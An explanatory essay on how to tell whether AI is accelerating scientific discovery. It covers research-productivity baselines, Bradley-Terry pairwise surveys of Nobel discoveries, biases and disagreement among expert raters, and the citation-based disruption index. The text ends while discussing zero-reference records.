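# Using expert ratings, citations and prizes to detect whether AI is speeding up science

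## What it would mean for science to speed up

Science speeds up when researchers make important discoveries faster than the earlier trend would suggest. Economists and metascientists, who use scientific methods to study science, have tried for years to measure the rate of discovery, mostly because they suspected it was falling. Progress in artificial intelligence has now given them reason to look for a rise. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it a day later with several proof-checkers, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most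 famous problem*.

A single famous proof can't show that science has sped up, because measuring a rate takes many results. Mathematics is also unusual because a proof needs no laboratory, patients or growing season. In August 2026, the AI evaluation group METR plotted public records of discoveries in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) and found a sharp rise in newly found software vulnerabilities, a probable rise in mathematical results and no clear change in how fast algorithms were improving. To show that AI is speeding up science as a whole, researchers therefore have to decide what to count and then estimate what the count would have been without AI.

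### Four quantities that people confuse

Arguments about the speed of science often go wrong because the two sides are measuring different things:

- the number of papers that researchers publish;
- the number of discoveries above a given significance, where significance is how much a discovery matters to a field or to the world, as people judge it or as records imply it;
- the average significance of the work published;
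- the number of discoveries per unit of research effort, such as per researcher or per dollar.

Strictly, science accelerates when the rate of discoveries of a given significance rises above what the earlier trend would predict. Other measures, such as the number of papers or their total significance, can move differently. Suppose that 5,000 researchers in a field publish 10,000 papers a year, ten of which report major discoveries, and that each major discovery counts for 1,000 points of significance and every other paper for one. If researchers and papers both double while major discoveries stay at ten, total significance rises by about half. It rises by about the same amount if only the major discoveries double, although the rate of major discoveries has increased only in this second case.

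| | Today | Researchers and papers double | Major discoveries double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Major discoveries per year | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Average points per paper | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Major discoveries per 1,000 researchers | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Total points | 19,990 | 29,990 | 29,980 |

In the middle column, the field's speed doubles if measured by the number of papers but halves if measured by major discoveries per researcher. Average significance drops by a quarter because thousands of extra minor papers dilute it, even though the ten major discoveries are as good as before. Total points are also a poor guide, because the total is almost the same whether the field doubles its minor papers or its major discoveries.

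Parts of mathematics may already resemble the middle column. Researchers posted 377 combinatorics papers to the preprint server arXiv in January 2026 and 743 in July, against a monthly average of 368 in 2025. METR warns that this count cannot be used to measure discoveries. Elsewhere, the increase in papers is generally smaller than many people assume. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined two decades of arXiv records in June and found that papers in the main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while other large categories had sped up only a little. Brand also found that papers did not contain more theorems, figures or tables than before.

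Brand's work also shows how much output per researcher depends on how papers are counted. Authors who had posted a paper before 2020 now appear on noticeably more papers a year. The increase almost disappeared when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors, because teams had grown.

### Rare discoveries and noisy counts

Counting only major discoveries avoids the dilution but leaves very little to count. A handful of results change what everyone else in a field can do, while most papers change little. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and a former biologist, guesses that biology produces about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress.

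If a field makes one major discovery a year on average, and the discoveries are independent of each other, it will make none in about 37% of years and three or more in about 8%. Suppose that AI then doubled the rate, so that the expected number over five years rose from five to ten. The old rate would still produce ten or more about 3% of the time, and the doubled rate would produce fewer than ten almost half the time, so an observer with five years of data could easily miss a real doubling. A tenfold rise would stand out within a single year, provided that people recognised the discoveries at once.

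Lowering the threshold for what counts as a discovery gives larger and steadier counts, but it also lets in the minor work that may be easiest for AI to produce. Software security provides an example because its records grade discoveries by their consequences. The security firm VulnCheck, whose figures METR quotes, counted 45 percent more newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10 percent more that attackers were known to have exploited. The gap may narrow, since exploitation can follow disclosure by months or years. For now, the size of the acceleration depends heavily on the threshold chosen.

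### What would have happened anyway

The baseline is the rate of discovery that one would expect had nothing changed. A natural choice is last decade's rate carried forward, but the best-known economic work on the subject suggests that this can mislead. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from an accounting identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

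"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the flow of new ideas divided by the number of researchers. Ideas have no natural unit, so the paper defines a steady flow of ideas as whatever produces steady percentage growth. Its clearest case is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The doubling held for nearly half a century, but by the time of the study it took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity also fell in work on crop yields and on deaths from cancer and heart disease. For the whole US economy, the paper estimates that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen 41-fold, or about 5 percent a year. At that rate productivity halves in a little under fourteen years, so research effort has to double in the same time to keep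 growth steady.

The meaning of a constant rate of discovery therefore depends on what happened to research effort. If effort kept growing as before, a constant rate is roughly the baseline and shows no sign of help from AI. If budgets stopped growing, a constant rate could hide a lot of help from AI. Suppose a field makes 100 discoveries a year, its effort stays flat, and its research productivity falls by 5 percent a year. After ten years, we would expect about 60 discoveries a year. If the field still made 100, it would be about two-thirds above its baseline.

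That calculation probably sets the baseline too low. Bloom and colleagues suggest that productivity in semiconductors may have fallen so fast because effort rose so fast, in which case a halt in hiring would also slow the decline. Their measure is of percentage growth in technology and the economy, and major discoveries need not follow the same pattern. Still, anyone claiming that science has sped up has to report research effort alongside discoveries. The economists measure effort for the whole economy by spending, so what laboratories spend on AI should count as effort too.

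In *Is Science Slowing Down?*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander accepts the data but disputes that they show a problem. He argues that anyone should have expected steady progress from exponentially growing effort. He calculates that if economic growth had kept pace with the number of researchers, it would have risen from 2 percent a year in 1930 to about 50 percent. He also reports that some economists at a conference wanted to compare the absolute number of transistors with the absolute number of researchers. Both rise exponentially, so productivity looks constant. Michael Webb, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a discovery typically improves a chip by some percentage, whether the chip holds a hundred transistors or a million. Webb's reasoning is persuasive for chips, but it has no obvious counterpart in fields where nobody can express a discovery as a percentage improvement.

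The cause of the decline affects how to project the baseline forward. *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (Ritter, 2026) contrasts the view of many economists, that discoveries get harder as knowledge accumulates, with that of the White House science office, which appears to blame institutional problems at funding agencies and universities. If the economists are right, the decline should continue, and AI would have to more than offset it for science to speed up. If the White House is right, reforming the funding agencies could raise the rate of discovery while scientists are adopting AI, and the two effects would be hard to tell apart.

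### Two opposite expectations

In *Could AI slow science?*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) expect AI to widen what they call the production-progress paradox. The output of papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but they argue that progress, meaning breakthroughs in understanding, has stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. They attribute this partly to limited attention. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, and as the number grows, they fall back on work that everyone already cites, so unfamiliar ideas have less chance of catching on. Career incentives also favor production over progress, because universities can count papers more easily than they can judge breakthroughs. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI tools that speed up writing and analysis to extra lanes on a highway where a toll booth causes the jam.

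They concede that each measure of progress has flaws, and that the evidence that progress has fallen relative to papers, researchers and money is much clearer than the evidence that it has fallen overall. The argument about attention also assumes that AI mainly adds more papers. The proofs of 2026 show that AI can also produce major results, but not whether such results have become more common across the sciences.

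Amodei predicts that "powerful AI", meaning millions of copies of systems more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as often. He concludes that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine would then fit into five to ten. He argues that biology is short of talent, and that AI could supply more of it. As evidence, he points out that the same few people often make several of the major discoveries, and that many discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took about 25 more years to turn it into a tool for general gene editing. He doesn't predict a hundredfold gain because cells take time to grow and some experiments have to follow others.

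Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, told Fortune (2026) that a "new golden era of discovery" would arrive within 10 to 15 years. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) note that such executives know the technology well, but that optimism also helps them raise money. They contrast these executives with the economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI is unlikely to change the process of science on a large scale within ten years.

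How much AI can speed up science depends mainly on how much of the time needed for a discovery goes to thinking and how much to other work. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but also that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Time saved at the desk speeds up discovery only if laboratories can test the extra ideas. Surveys of scientists' expectations are less helpful. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) found that 98 percent of respondents expected AI to raise the rate of discovery in their field, but the study drew on scientists enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

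Both camps expect more papers but different numbers of major discoveries, so the count of discoveries can decide between them. Amodei's figures imply about ten discoveries a year on the scale of CRISPR, up from one, whereas Kapoor and Narayanan's argument implies that the count will stay flat or fall.

### Records of importance, their delays and their causes

Researchers can use four kinds of evidence to study that count. They can ask experts to rate past discoveries in hindsight. They can compute a disruption index, a score from −1 to +1 that is high when later papers cite a work without citing the works it built on. They can measure the delay between a discovery and its Nobel Prize, because a longer delay may mean a shortage of recent work worth honouring. They can also use a wider range of prizes to count how many honoured discoveries date from each period.

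All of these records have a recognition lag, the time between a discovery and the rating, citation or prize that marks it as important. A prize list compiled today will contain few discoveries from the 2020s, however good the decade turns out to be, because committees have not yet got to them. Statisticians call this undercounting of recent cases "right truncation", and on a chart it looks like a slowdown. Counts of solved problems and improved best results are available much sooner, but they cover only fields that list their open problems or track their best results.

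Even a clear rise above the baseline doesn't show how much of the change AI caused. Anthropic has had to define both a baseline and a test of cause for its own research. Under its safety policy, progress counts as dramatically accelerated when AI capabilities improve, or the company expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The company must also find it plausible that AI's automation of research caused the speed-up, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judges from an investigation by her colleagues at METR that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Using the fastest earlier rate as the baseline, rather than the average, makes it harder to mistake an ordinary good period for acceleration. A single company can also look up its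 own computing power and staff numbers, but biology and physics have no such shared records, and their budgets, instruments and funding rules can all change while AI spreads.

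## Asking experts to rate past discoveries

No instrument can measure a discovery's importance, and METR points out that physicists, chemists and biologists usually judge one another's work qualitatively. The most direct way to measure importance is therefore to collect many of these judgments and turn them into scores. Researchers have done this mainly to compare decades, and sometimes to check whether citation indices track importance. Such a survey requires choosing the discoveries and the judges, asking questions the judges can answer, and combining their answers.

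### From single comparisons to scores

Prize lists are the easiest source of discoveries to rate, because a committee has already sorted through the candidates and most raters will have heard of the winners. The raters are usually academics in the discoveries' field, since they need to know work from several decades.

Judges who score discoveries from one to ten will probably differ on what a seven means. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem. The researcher shows each judge two discoveries at a time, asks which is more important, and combines many answers into a ranking, although no judge has seen the whole list.

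The usual way to combine the answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each discovery *i* a positive score *s_i* and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

where P is the probability that a judge prefers *i* to *j*. Suppose that discoveries A, B and C have scores of 4, 2 and 1. Judges should prefer A to B 4/6 of the time, or 67 percent. They should prefer B to C 2/3 of the time, also 67 percent, and A to C 4/5 of the time, or 80 percent. Only the ratios matter, so scores of 40, 20 and 10 would give the same predictions.

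In a real survey the analyst has the answers and needs to find the scores. Suppose that judges compare each pair 30 times, with these results:

| | Wins over A | Wins over B | Wins over C | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| B | 10 | – | 20 | 30 |
| C | 6 | 10 | – | 16 |

The best-fitting scores make each discovery's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 do this. For A, the expected number is 30 × 4/6 + 30 × 4/5 = 44. A computer finds the scores by starting with a guess, such as 1 for every discovery, and correcting it repeatedly. At each step, it updates every discovery's score. It divides the number of comparisons with each opponent by the sum of the two current scores, adds up the results, and divides the discovery's total wins by that total. In this example, the scores are in the ratio 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 after one step and 3.50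 : 2.04 : 1 after two, and they settle at 4 : 2 : 1.

The model also predicts the results of comparisons that nobody made. If judges had compared only A with B and B with C, the scores would still imply that A beats C 80 percent of the time. This is useful because 90 discoveries make 4,005 possible pairs, far more than most surveys can cover. But the model assumes that all judges share a single scale of importance. If theorists strongly prefer A to B and experimenters strongly prefer B to A, the model will rate A and B as equal and hide the disagreement.

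### A survey of Nobel Prizes

In 2018 Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen published the best-known survey of this kind in *The Atlantic*. They asked scientists to compare Nobel Prize-winning discoveries in their own fields. A physicist might have been asked whether the neutron or the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, contributed more to scientific understanding. For physics, 93 academics from top-ranked departments judged 1,370 pairs, according to extracts in Slashdot's *Science is Getting Less Bang for Its Buck*. The survey covered 1901 to 1990, and Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by the year it was made, not the year of the award, as the blog Nanopolitan (2018) notes.

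They then estimated how likely a judge was to prefer a random discovery from one decade to one from another. In physics, the first decade did badly. The Nobel committee was still working out what the prize was for, and one winning invention was a better way to light lighthouses and buoys. The discoveries of the 1910s to the 1930s, when physicists developed quantum mechanics, did best. According to UnHerd, physics reached another high point in the 1960s and then declined.

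Chemists and life scientists compared the prizes in their own fields, and the results differed from those in physics. In *Science is getting harder*, the economist Matt Clancy reports that discoveries from the second half of the century were rated above those from the first half in both chemistry and medicine, with no obvious trend within the second half in either field. Collison and Nielsen compared these results with the steep growth in doctorates, publications and public funding since the 1960s, and concluded that understanding had not grown in proportion to effort.

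Collison and Nielsen's graph stops at the end of the 1980s. By 2018 the Nobel physics committee had honoured only three discoveries made since 1990, too few for a good estimate, according to the extract in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). Collison and Nielsen thought the shortage was a bad sign for physics. But there would also be a shortage if recent discoveries hadn't yet had time to win prizes (right truncation), so it doesn't show whether physics slowed down after 1990, let alone whether AI has changed anything.

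The survey is also smaller than it looks. The Wolf Report's *Is science stagnant, a rant*, a newsletter post hostile to the whole exercise, gives some details of the method. Collison and Nielsen approached about 1,000 physicists at 54 universities, and 93 took part. Each received 20 pairs of discoveries, or 1,860 in all, but they left 490 pairs unanswered because they did not know one or both discoveries. The post also criticizes the survey for not asking the judges to rate the same pairs again later, which would have shown whether their answers were stable.

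The survey's 1,370 comparisons covered about 90 discoveries, so each discovery appeared in about 30 comparisons and each decade in about 300. Chance alone would typically move a discovery's share of wins by about nine percentage points and a decade's by about three. The survey was therefore large enough to compare decades but too small to rank individual discoveries.

A more basic limit is that the survey could not measure how often scientists make major discoveries. The committee makes one award a year in each field, whether scientists made two major discoveries that year or twenty. Comparing winners therefore shows only how good the honoured discoveries are. A rise in the rate of discovery could show up only indirectly, if it gave the committee better candidates to choose from.

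### Should more scientists have produced better winners?

Clancy uses this indirect link to argue that science has become harder. The number of papers and scientists rose substantially between 1950 and 1980. If the committee picks the best discovery from a larger pool, the winner should be better on average, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. But the chemists and life scientists saw no such improvement.

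The argument implies a specific number, so it can be tested. Suppose that every paper from two periods is equally likely to be the best. If five of every six papers come from the later period, the best paper has a five-in-six chance of coming from that period. This is the Bradley-Terry rule again, with the number of papers as the score. The number of papers grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, or about fivefold every 30 years, so a winner from 1980 should beat a winner from 1950 about 83 percent of the time.

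Judges' mistakes pull the later winner's win rate towards 50 percent. If judges pick the more important discovery 65 percent of the time, as studies of disagreement between experts roughly imply, the later winner should beat the earlier one about 60 percent of the time. A survey as large as the one in physics would probably detect an advantage of that size over three decades.

Clancy's argument therefore partly holds up. The flat results are hard to reconcile with every extra paper having the same chance of being a great one, and Clancy himself calls the expected rise in candidates naive. The results fit a field in which the number of papers grows while the number of major discoveries stays about the same, but they do not show that the number of major discoveries fell.

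The argument also depends on committees having kept choosing in the same way. The bibliometric study *Why it has become more difficult to predict Nobel Prize winners* (2008) found that fewer of the most highly cited physicists won in later decades, so the later winners may not be the best of their pool. Committees may also have a growing backlog. *The Nobel Prize delay* (2014) suggests that important discoveries may be becoming more common and that, because a single prize can honour no more than two discoveries, committees have to reach further into the past to avoid missing worthy winners. The paper also gives a reason to doubt this, which is that a committee would be unlikely to keep an exceptional discovery waiting while it honoured lesser ones.

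By the same arithmetic, a survey of prizewinners would be a weak test of whether AI is helping. If AI tripled the number of serious candidates, the new winners should beat the old ones 75 percent of the time with perfect judges, but only about 58 percent of the time with judges who are right 65 percent of the time. That is eight points above the 50 percent expected with no change, and the shift would appear only after the committee had started awarding prizes for the new work.

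### What distorts the ratings

Experts tend to prefer work they know, so they are not neutral judges of the importance of topics they have worked on. Radicchi, Weissman and Bollen (2016), in *Quantifying perceived impact of scientific publications*, asked 1,819 researchers to make about 12,000 pairwise comparisons between papers, choosing the one that had more influence on their own research. Some comparisons set a researcher's own paper against one of the most cited papers in that researcher's reference lists. The researcher's own paper had more citations in only 0.5 percent of these pairs, but researchers preferred it 61 percent of the time. Part of this preference may be reasonable, because scientists build on their own past work and the question was about influence on their research.

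Prestige has a similar effect. In *The Assessment of Science*, Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki (2013) compared biomedical papers with 90 to 110 citations each. Experts rated papers from the most cited journals "exceptional" about ten times as often as papers from less cited ones. Better journals may attract better papers, but evidence suggests that the journal's name also matters in itself. *The impact factor's Matthew effect* (2009) examined papers published in two different journals and found that the copy in the more prestigious journal received about twice as many citations as the other.

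Textbooks probably sway ratings of old discoveries as journal names sway ratings of new papers. Judges recognise the discoveries that every student learns and may skip the rest. The skipped pairs in the Nobel survey can also make a decade look better than it was. If the forgotten discoveries are mostly the less important ones, skipping them removes comparisons that their decade would probably have lost.

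Hindsight is harder to deal with, because some of it is useful. A discovery's significance depends largely on its consequences, which take time to appear. But a judge who knows those consequences may credit the discovery with what later scientists made of it. The Wellcome Trust, a biomedical charity, once collected ratings that were nearly free of hindsight. In *Looking for Landmarks*, Allen, Jones and colleagues (2009) had 16 reviewers rate papers that Wellcome had helped to fund, all published within the previous six months. Two reviewers placed each paper in one of four categories, from "for the record" to "landmark". For six papers, both reviewers chose "landmark".

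Three years later, those six had between 27 and 244 citations each, against an average of about 19 for all the papers. A separate panel of experts, who recommend notable papers for the subscription service F1000, had picked only three of the six. A paper that had scored 3 out of 8 had 174 citations, more than three of the landmarks had. Citations are an imperfect check, but these mismatches suggest that a rating made at six months and one made decades later measure different things and should not be compared as if they were the same.

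Standards also change between generations. The people who gave a prize for lighting lighthouses evidently thought the work deserved it, but the physicists of 2018 disagreed. Today's judges learned physics from a syllabus built around quantum mechanics, so they are very likely to rate its founding discoveries highly. The effect of a judge's age is less clear. Clancy reports a suggestion by Cui, Wu and Evans that scientists increasingly cite old work because the workforce is ageing and older scientists know older papers better. Yet Radicchi and colleagues found no systematic preference for older or newer papers when researchers compared highly cited work by other people. A survey can check for such effects by recording each judge's specialty and year of doctorate, then comparing rankings across groups.

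Older discoveries have had more time to prove their worth. By 2018 the neutron, discovered in 1932, had had 86 years to lead to further work, and the microwave background, discovered in 1965, had had 53. This advantage would produce an apparent decline even if the quality of discoveries had stayed the same. It may explain part of the fall in physics, though it can't explain why the oldest decade did badly or why the 1960s did well. In chemistry and medicine, newer work was rated higher despite having had less time, so the true improvement may be larger than the survey found. A survey next year comparing discoveries from 2026 with those from 1996 would probably find a slowdown even if there were none, because the older work has had 30 more years to prove its worth.

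Prize lists also leave out much important work, including whole fields. Over the first six and a half decades of the physics prize, the most-nominated scientist won that year less than half the time, according to Physics Today's *How Nobel favorites have fared* (2017). The mathematician Henri Poincaré never won, although 59 percent of nominators named him in 1910. A historical article in Physics World mentions the objection that the physics prize passed over most of geophysics, astrophysics and mathematical physics. *An empirical study of the per capita yield of science Nobel prizes* (2018) notes that no science Nobel covers computer science, where AI tools could be expected to have an early effect.

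### How far experts agree

Even without these biases, experts often disagree about the same work. In the Wellcome study, Allen and colleagues calculated a weighted kappa of 0.132, where 0 means the two reviewers agreed no more often than chance and 1 means they always agreed. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki reanalyzed the same ratings along with a larger set of papers from F1000.

| | Wellcome papers | F1000 papers |
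|---|---|---|
| Two experts gave the same score | 47% | 50% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 40% | 40% |
| Correlation between two experts' scores | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| The same, after removing the effect of the journal | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Correlation between score and citations about six years later | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| The same, after removing the effect of the journal | 0.15 | 0.11 |

The figures that remove the effect of the journal are probably too pessimistic, because publication in a good journal is some evidence of quality. The figures that include it are too optimistic, because experts agree partly as a result of seeing the same famous journal's name. Eyre-Walker and Stoletzki conclude that the true figure is in between, and that an expert's score consists mostly of error. They studied ordinary recent papers. Experts may agree more about celebrated old discoveries, whose reputations have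 had time to settle, but prizewinners are all good, which makes them harder to tell apart.

More judges can reduce random error. If two judges' scores correlate at r, the average scores of two separate panels of n judges should correlate at nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). To reach a correlation of 0.8 between panels, a researcher would need about seven judges per discovery if r is 0.36, and about 23 if r is 0.15. The Wellcome study used two judges. But a larger panel doesn't reduce errors that the judges share, such as overrating discoveries published in a prestigious journal.

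Experts seem to judge papers better when they know them equally well. When Radicchi and colleagues asked researchers to compare two of their own papers, the researchers preferred the more cited one 61 percent of the time, and nearly 75 percent of the time when the gap was 50 citations or more. Between two highly cited papers by other people, they preferred the more cited one only 51 percent of the time. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) offers similar evidence. Authors who had submitted several AI papers ranked them, and over the next 16 months the highly ranked papers received about twice as many citations as the low-ranked ones. Authors may be useful judges of which of their own results matter most, even though they are poor at judging their own work against other people's.

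### Rating discoveries at the same age

A survey can detect acceleration only if judges rate every discovery at the same age. They might rate the discoveries of 2026 in 2031 and those of 2031 in 2036, so that each group has had five years to show its consequences. Earlier discoveries are hard to use as a baseline, because nobody can now collect five-year ratings of the discoveries of 2010 from judges who know what happened after 2015. Ratings made at the time and kept are therefore valuable.

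The Wellcome ratings are one such record. In December 2005, reviewers rated 687 papers that were at most six months old and judged 9 percent of them to be at least a "major addition to knowledge". A researcher could give new reviewers the same instructions and a similar number of papers from 2026. With samples of this size, chance would typically move the gap between the two shares by about two percentage points, so a rise from 9 to 18 percent would be clear. The researcher would also have to multiply each share by the number of papers that Wellcome-funded scientists published that year, since the same share of twice as many papers is twice as many discoveries. A change in what Wellcome funds could also change the result, even if the speed of science stayed the same.

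The new judges might be more generous than the old ones. Researchers can check for this with anchor items, a fixed set of discoveries that appears in every round of the survey. Suppose one anchor has a score of 1. If judges in the first round prefer a new discovery, D, to the anchor 67 percent of the time, D scores 2 under the Bradley-Terry rule. If judges five years later prefer another discovery, E, to the same anchor half the time, E scores 1. D is then rated twice as highly as E, although no judge compared the two.

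This works only if the anchor's reputation doesn't change between the two rounds. If it doubled, E's real score would be 2, the same as D's, and the survey would wrongly show a halving. With ten or more anchors, an analyst can find and drop one whose reputation changes relative to the others, but can't detect a rise in all of them together. It would help to give judges a short description of each anchor as it stood at the same age as the new discoveries, leaving out later developments. Little-known anchors would work better for this than famous ones such as penicillin, because judges can't forget what they already know.

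Researchers can also use an anchor as a threshold and count how many discoveries from each year beat it in more than half of comparisons. They should not set a quota for each year, because that would fix the count in advance, as it does for the Nobel Prizes. Mathematicians can even rank open problems before anyone solves them. METR notes that Thomas Bloom did this in April 2026 for problems posed by Paul Erdős.

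Counting discoveries above a threshold can show a false acceleration when the number of minor papers grows. In the earlier example of a field with 10,000 papers and ten major discoveries a year, suppose that judges wrongly place one minor paper in a thousand above the threshold. The survey will count about 20 major discoveries, half of them false. If AI doubles the number of papers but adds no major discoveries, the count will rise to about 30, and the entire 50 percent increase will come from errors. To prevent this, the survey's organizers can send every paper that passes the first round to a second, larger panel that does not know the first panel's scores. If the second panel's errors are independent of the first's and just as rare, almost no false discoveries will get through.

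A programme of this kind needs a great many ratings. AI models could supply them cheaply, but the evidence so far on how well their judgements match those of experts is mixed. In *HybridQuestion* (2026), AI agents and human experts largely agreed on the top ten scientific breakthroughs of 2025 but diverged on the biggest questions for 2026. *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026) compared AI judges with a human panel on research proposals. The scores of the best AI judge, a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, correlated at 0.46 with the panel's and were consistently too low. The AI judges could match the panel's average scores without reliably telling strong proposals from weak ones. They might help to sort a large pool, but using them to decide whether AI has made science better is open to the objection that they may favour work that resembles their own.

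Some judges may mark down a result because a machine produced it, and others may be impressed for the same reason. The organisers should therefore remove authors' names, journal titles and statements about AI use before judges see a paper. They can also test for bias by showing the AI statement to a random half of the judges and hiding it from the rest. If the two halves give the same ratings, the label makes little difference. If they don't, the gap estimates the bias, and the organisers should use the ratings made without the label. Masking will fail for the most famous results, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. METR credits that counterexample to a mathematician working with Claude in 2026. For such results, the organisers can ask each judge afterwards whether they recognised the work, and report the count of discoveries with and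 without the ratings of those who did.

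## Calculating a disruption index from citations

Expert surveys are slow and cover at most a few thousand works. Citation databases cover tens of millions, and a computer can score most of them with a disruption index. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith devised the index for patents in 2017. *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* (Leibel and Bornmann, 2023) traces the idea to older research that sorted new technologies by whether they destroyed or enhanced existing firms' skills. Funk and Owen-Smith thought the difference was a matter of degree. They also objected that a citation count shows how much people use an invention but not whether it strengthens or displaces what came before.

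Their index is based on how later authors cite a work. If the work replaces the ones it built on, they should cite it and stop citing its references. If it extends them, they should cite it together with its references. In a 2019 *Nature* article, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans applied the index to scientific papers, and most of the research on it has come since then.

### Three counts and a formula

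To score a work, known as the focal work, an analyst sorts later papers into three groups and counts each group:

- *n_i* is the number that cite the focal work but none of its references;
- *n_j* is the number that cite the focal work and at least one of its references;
- *n_k* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal work.

The disruption index is then

CD = (n_i − n_j) / (n_i + n_j + n_k)

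The CD index is +1 when every later paper counted cites the focal work but none of its references, and −1 when every one cites both the focal work and at least one of its references.

Suppose that 40 papers cite only the focal work, 20 cite both it and its references, and 140 cite only the references. CD is (40 − 20) / 200, or 0.10. If 280 papers cited only the references instead, CD would fall to 20 / 340, or about 0.06, even though the same 60 papers cite the focal work. The number of papers and the length of reference lists have both grown for decades, which tends to raise *n_k*, the number of papers that cite only the references. This is one reason researchers dispute whether the historical fall in the index is real.

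A larger *n_k* raises the score when the score is negative. If the first two counts were the other way round, with 20 papers citing only the focal work and 40 citing it with its references, doubling *n_k* would raise CD from −0.10 to −0.06. Leibel and Bornmann call this an inconsistency, since *n_k* was supposed to weaken a claim to disruption. In practice *n_k* is usually so much larger than the other two counts that it pushes almost every score close to zero. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025) reports a median score of about −0.0001 for journal articles.

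The simplest remedy is to leave *n_k* out. In the example the score is then 20 / 60, or 0.33, both before and after the references become more popular. Another variant keeps *n_k* but counts a paper in *n_j* only if it cites at least five of the focal work's references. Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* because sharing one or two references with the focal work is weak evidence that a later paper depends on them. A field's most famous paper, for instance, appears in nearly every reference list. If five of the 20 papers in the example pass this test, the scores are as follows.

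| Version | *n_k* = 140 | *n_k* = 280 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CD | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Without *n_k* | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| At least five shared references | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Leaving out *n_k* discards information about whether the focal work drew attention away from its predecessors or was a minor paper in a busy field. Without it, a paper with three citations, two of them from papers that cite none of its references, scores 0.33, the same as the paper with 60 citations. The original index has the same weakness when no other papers cite the references. Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, use the three-citation paper as their example and say that no one would consider it a major breakthrough.

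### What the analyst has to decide

The formula leaves several decisions open, and each can change the result.

The citation window is the period after publication in which citations count. The most common choice, CD5, uses the first five years. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) is a recent paper that uses it. (The variant that requires five shared references is often called DI5, which is easy to confuse with CD5.) A five-year window gives every paper the same amount of time and produces a score fairly soon. Counting all citations to date is fairer to papers that the field was slow to notice, but scores tend to rise with age. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026), in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, compared scores at five and ten years for about six million papers, and more than 60 percent of the papers scored higher at ten. An analyst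 who counts all citations to date will therefore tend to find older papers more disruptive than newer ones even if nothing has changed, so a fixed window is safer for comparing years.

The choice of database is mostly between curation and coverage. The Web of Science is a curated commercial index. OpenAlex is free, so anyone can check a result, and it covers more kinds of publication, but more of its records have missing or incomplete reference lists. A single missing citation can change CD from −1 to +1. This happens when only one later paper cites the focal work or its only reference, and it cites both, but the database has missed its link to the reference. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, give this sensitivity as a main reason for wanting a different measure. Such errors are worst for papers with few citations,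 which are most papers.

Analysts also have to decide which types of document to include. Including every type avoids relying on labels, which some databases don't have. Zhou and colleagues had to train a language model to tell reviews from original research. But some documents get high scores for reasons unrelated to discovery. Among the 120,179 biomedical papers that Bornmann and colleagues scored, "Cancer statistics, 2010", one of a series of annual reports, had the highest CD, 0.677. Authors cite the report for its figures and have no reason to cite its sources.

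Zero-reference records are database entries that list no references. Later papers have none of the focal work's references to cite, so *n_j* and *n_k* are both zero and CD is 1 as soon as anyone cites the work. A few such papers do cite nothing, but Fang and Evans (2025), in *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science*, think that most of these records are gaps in the database. They repeated a check that Wu, Wang and Evans had offered in support of the index. Review articles summarise other people's work, so they should score lower than the papers they review. The reviews did score lower, at −0.001 on average against 0.018. Fang and Evans then removed the zero-reference records, which were under 1 percent of the reviews and about 2.5 percent of the reviewed papers. The reviews now scored slightly higher, at −0.006 against −0.007.

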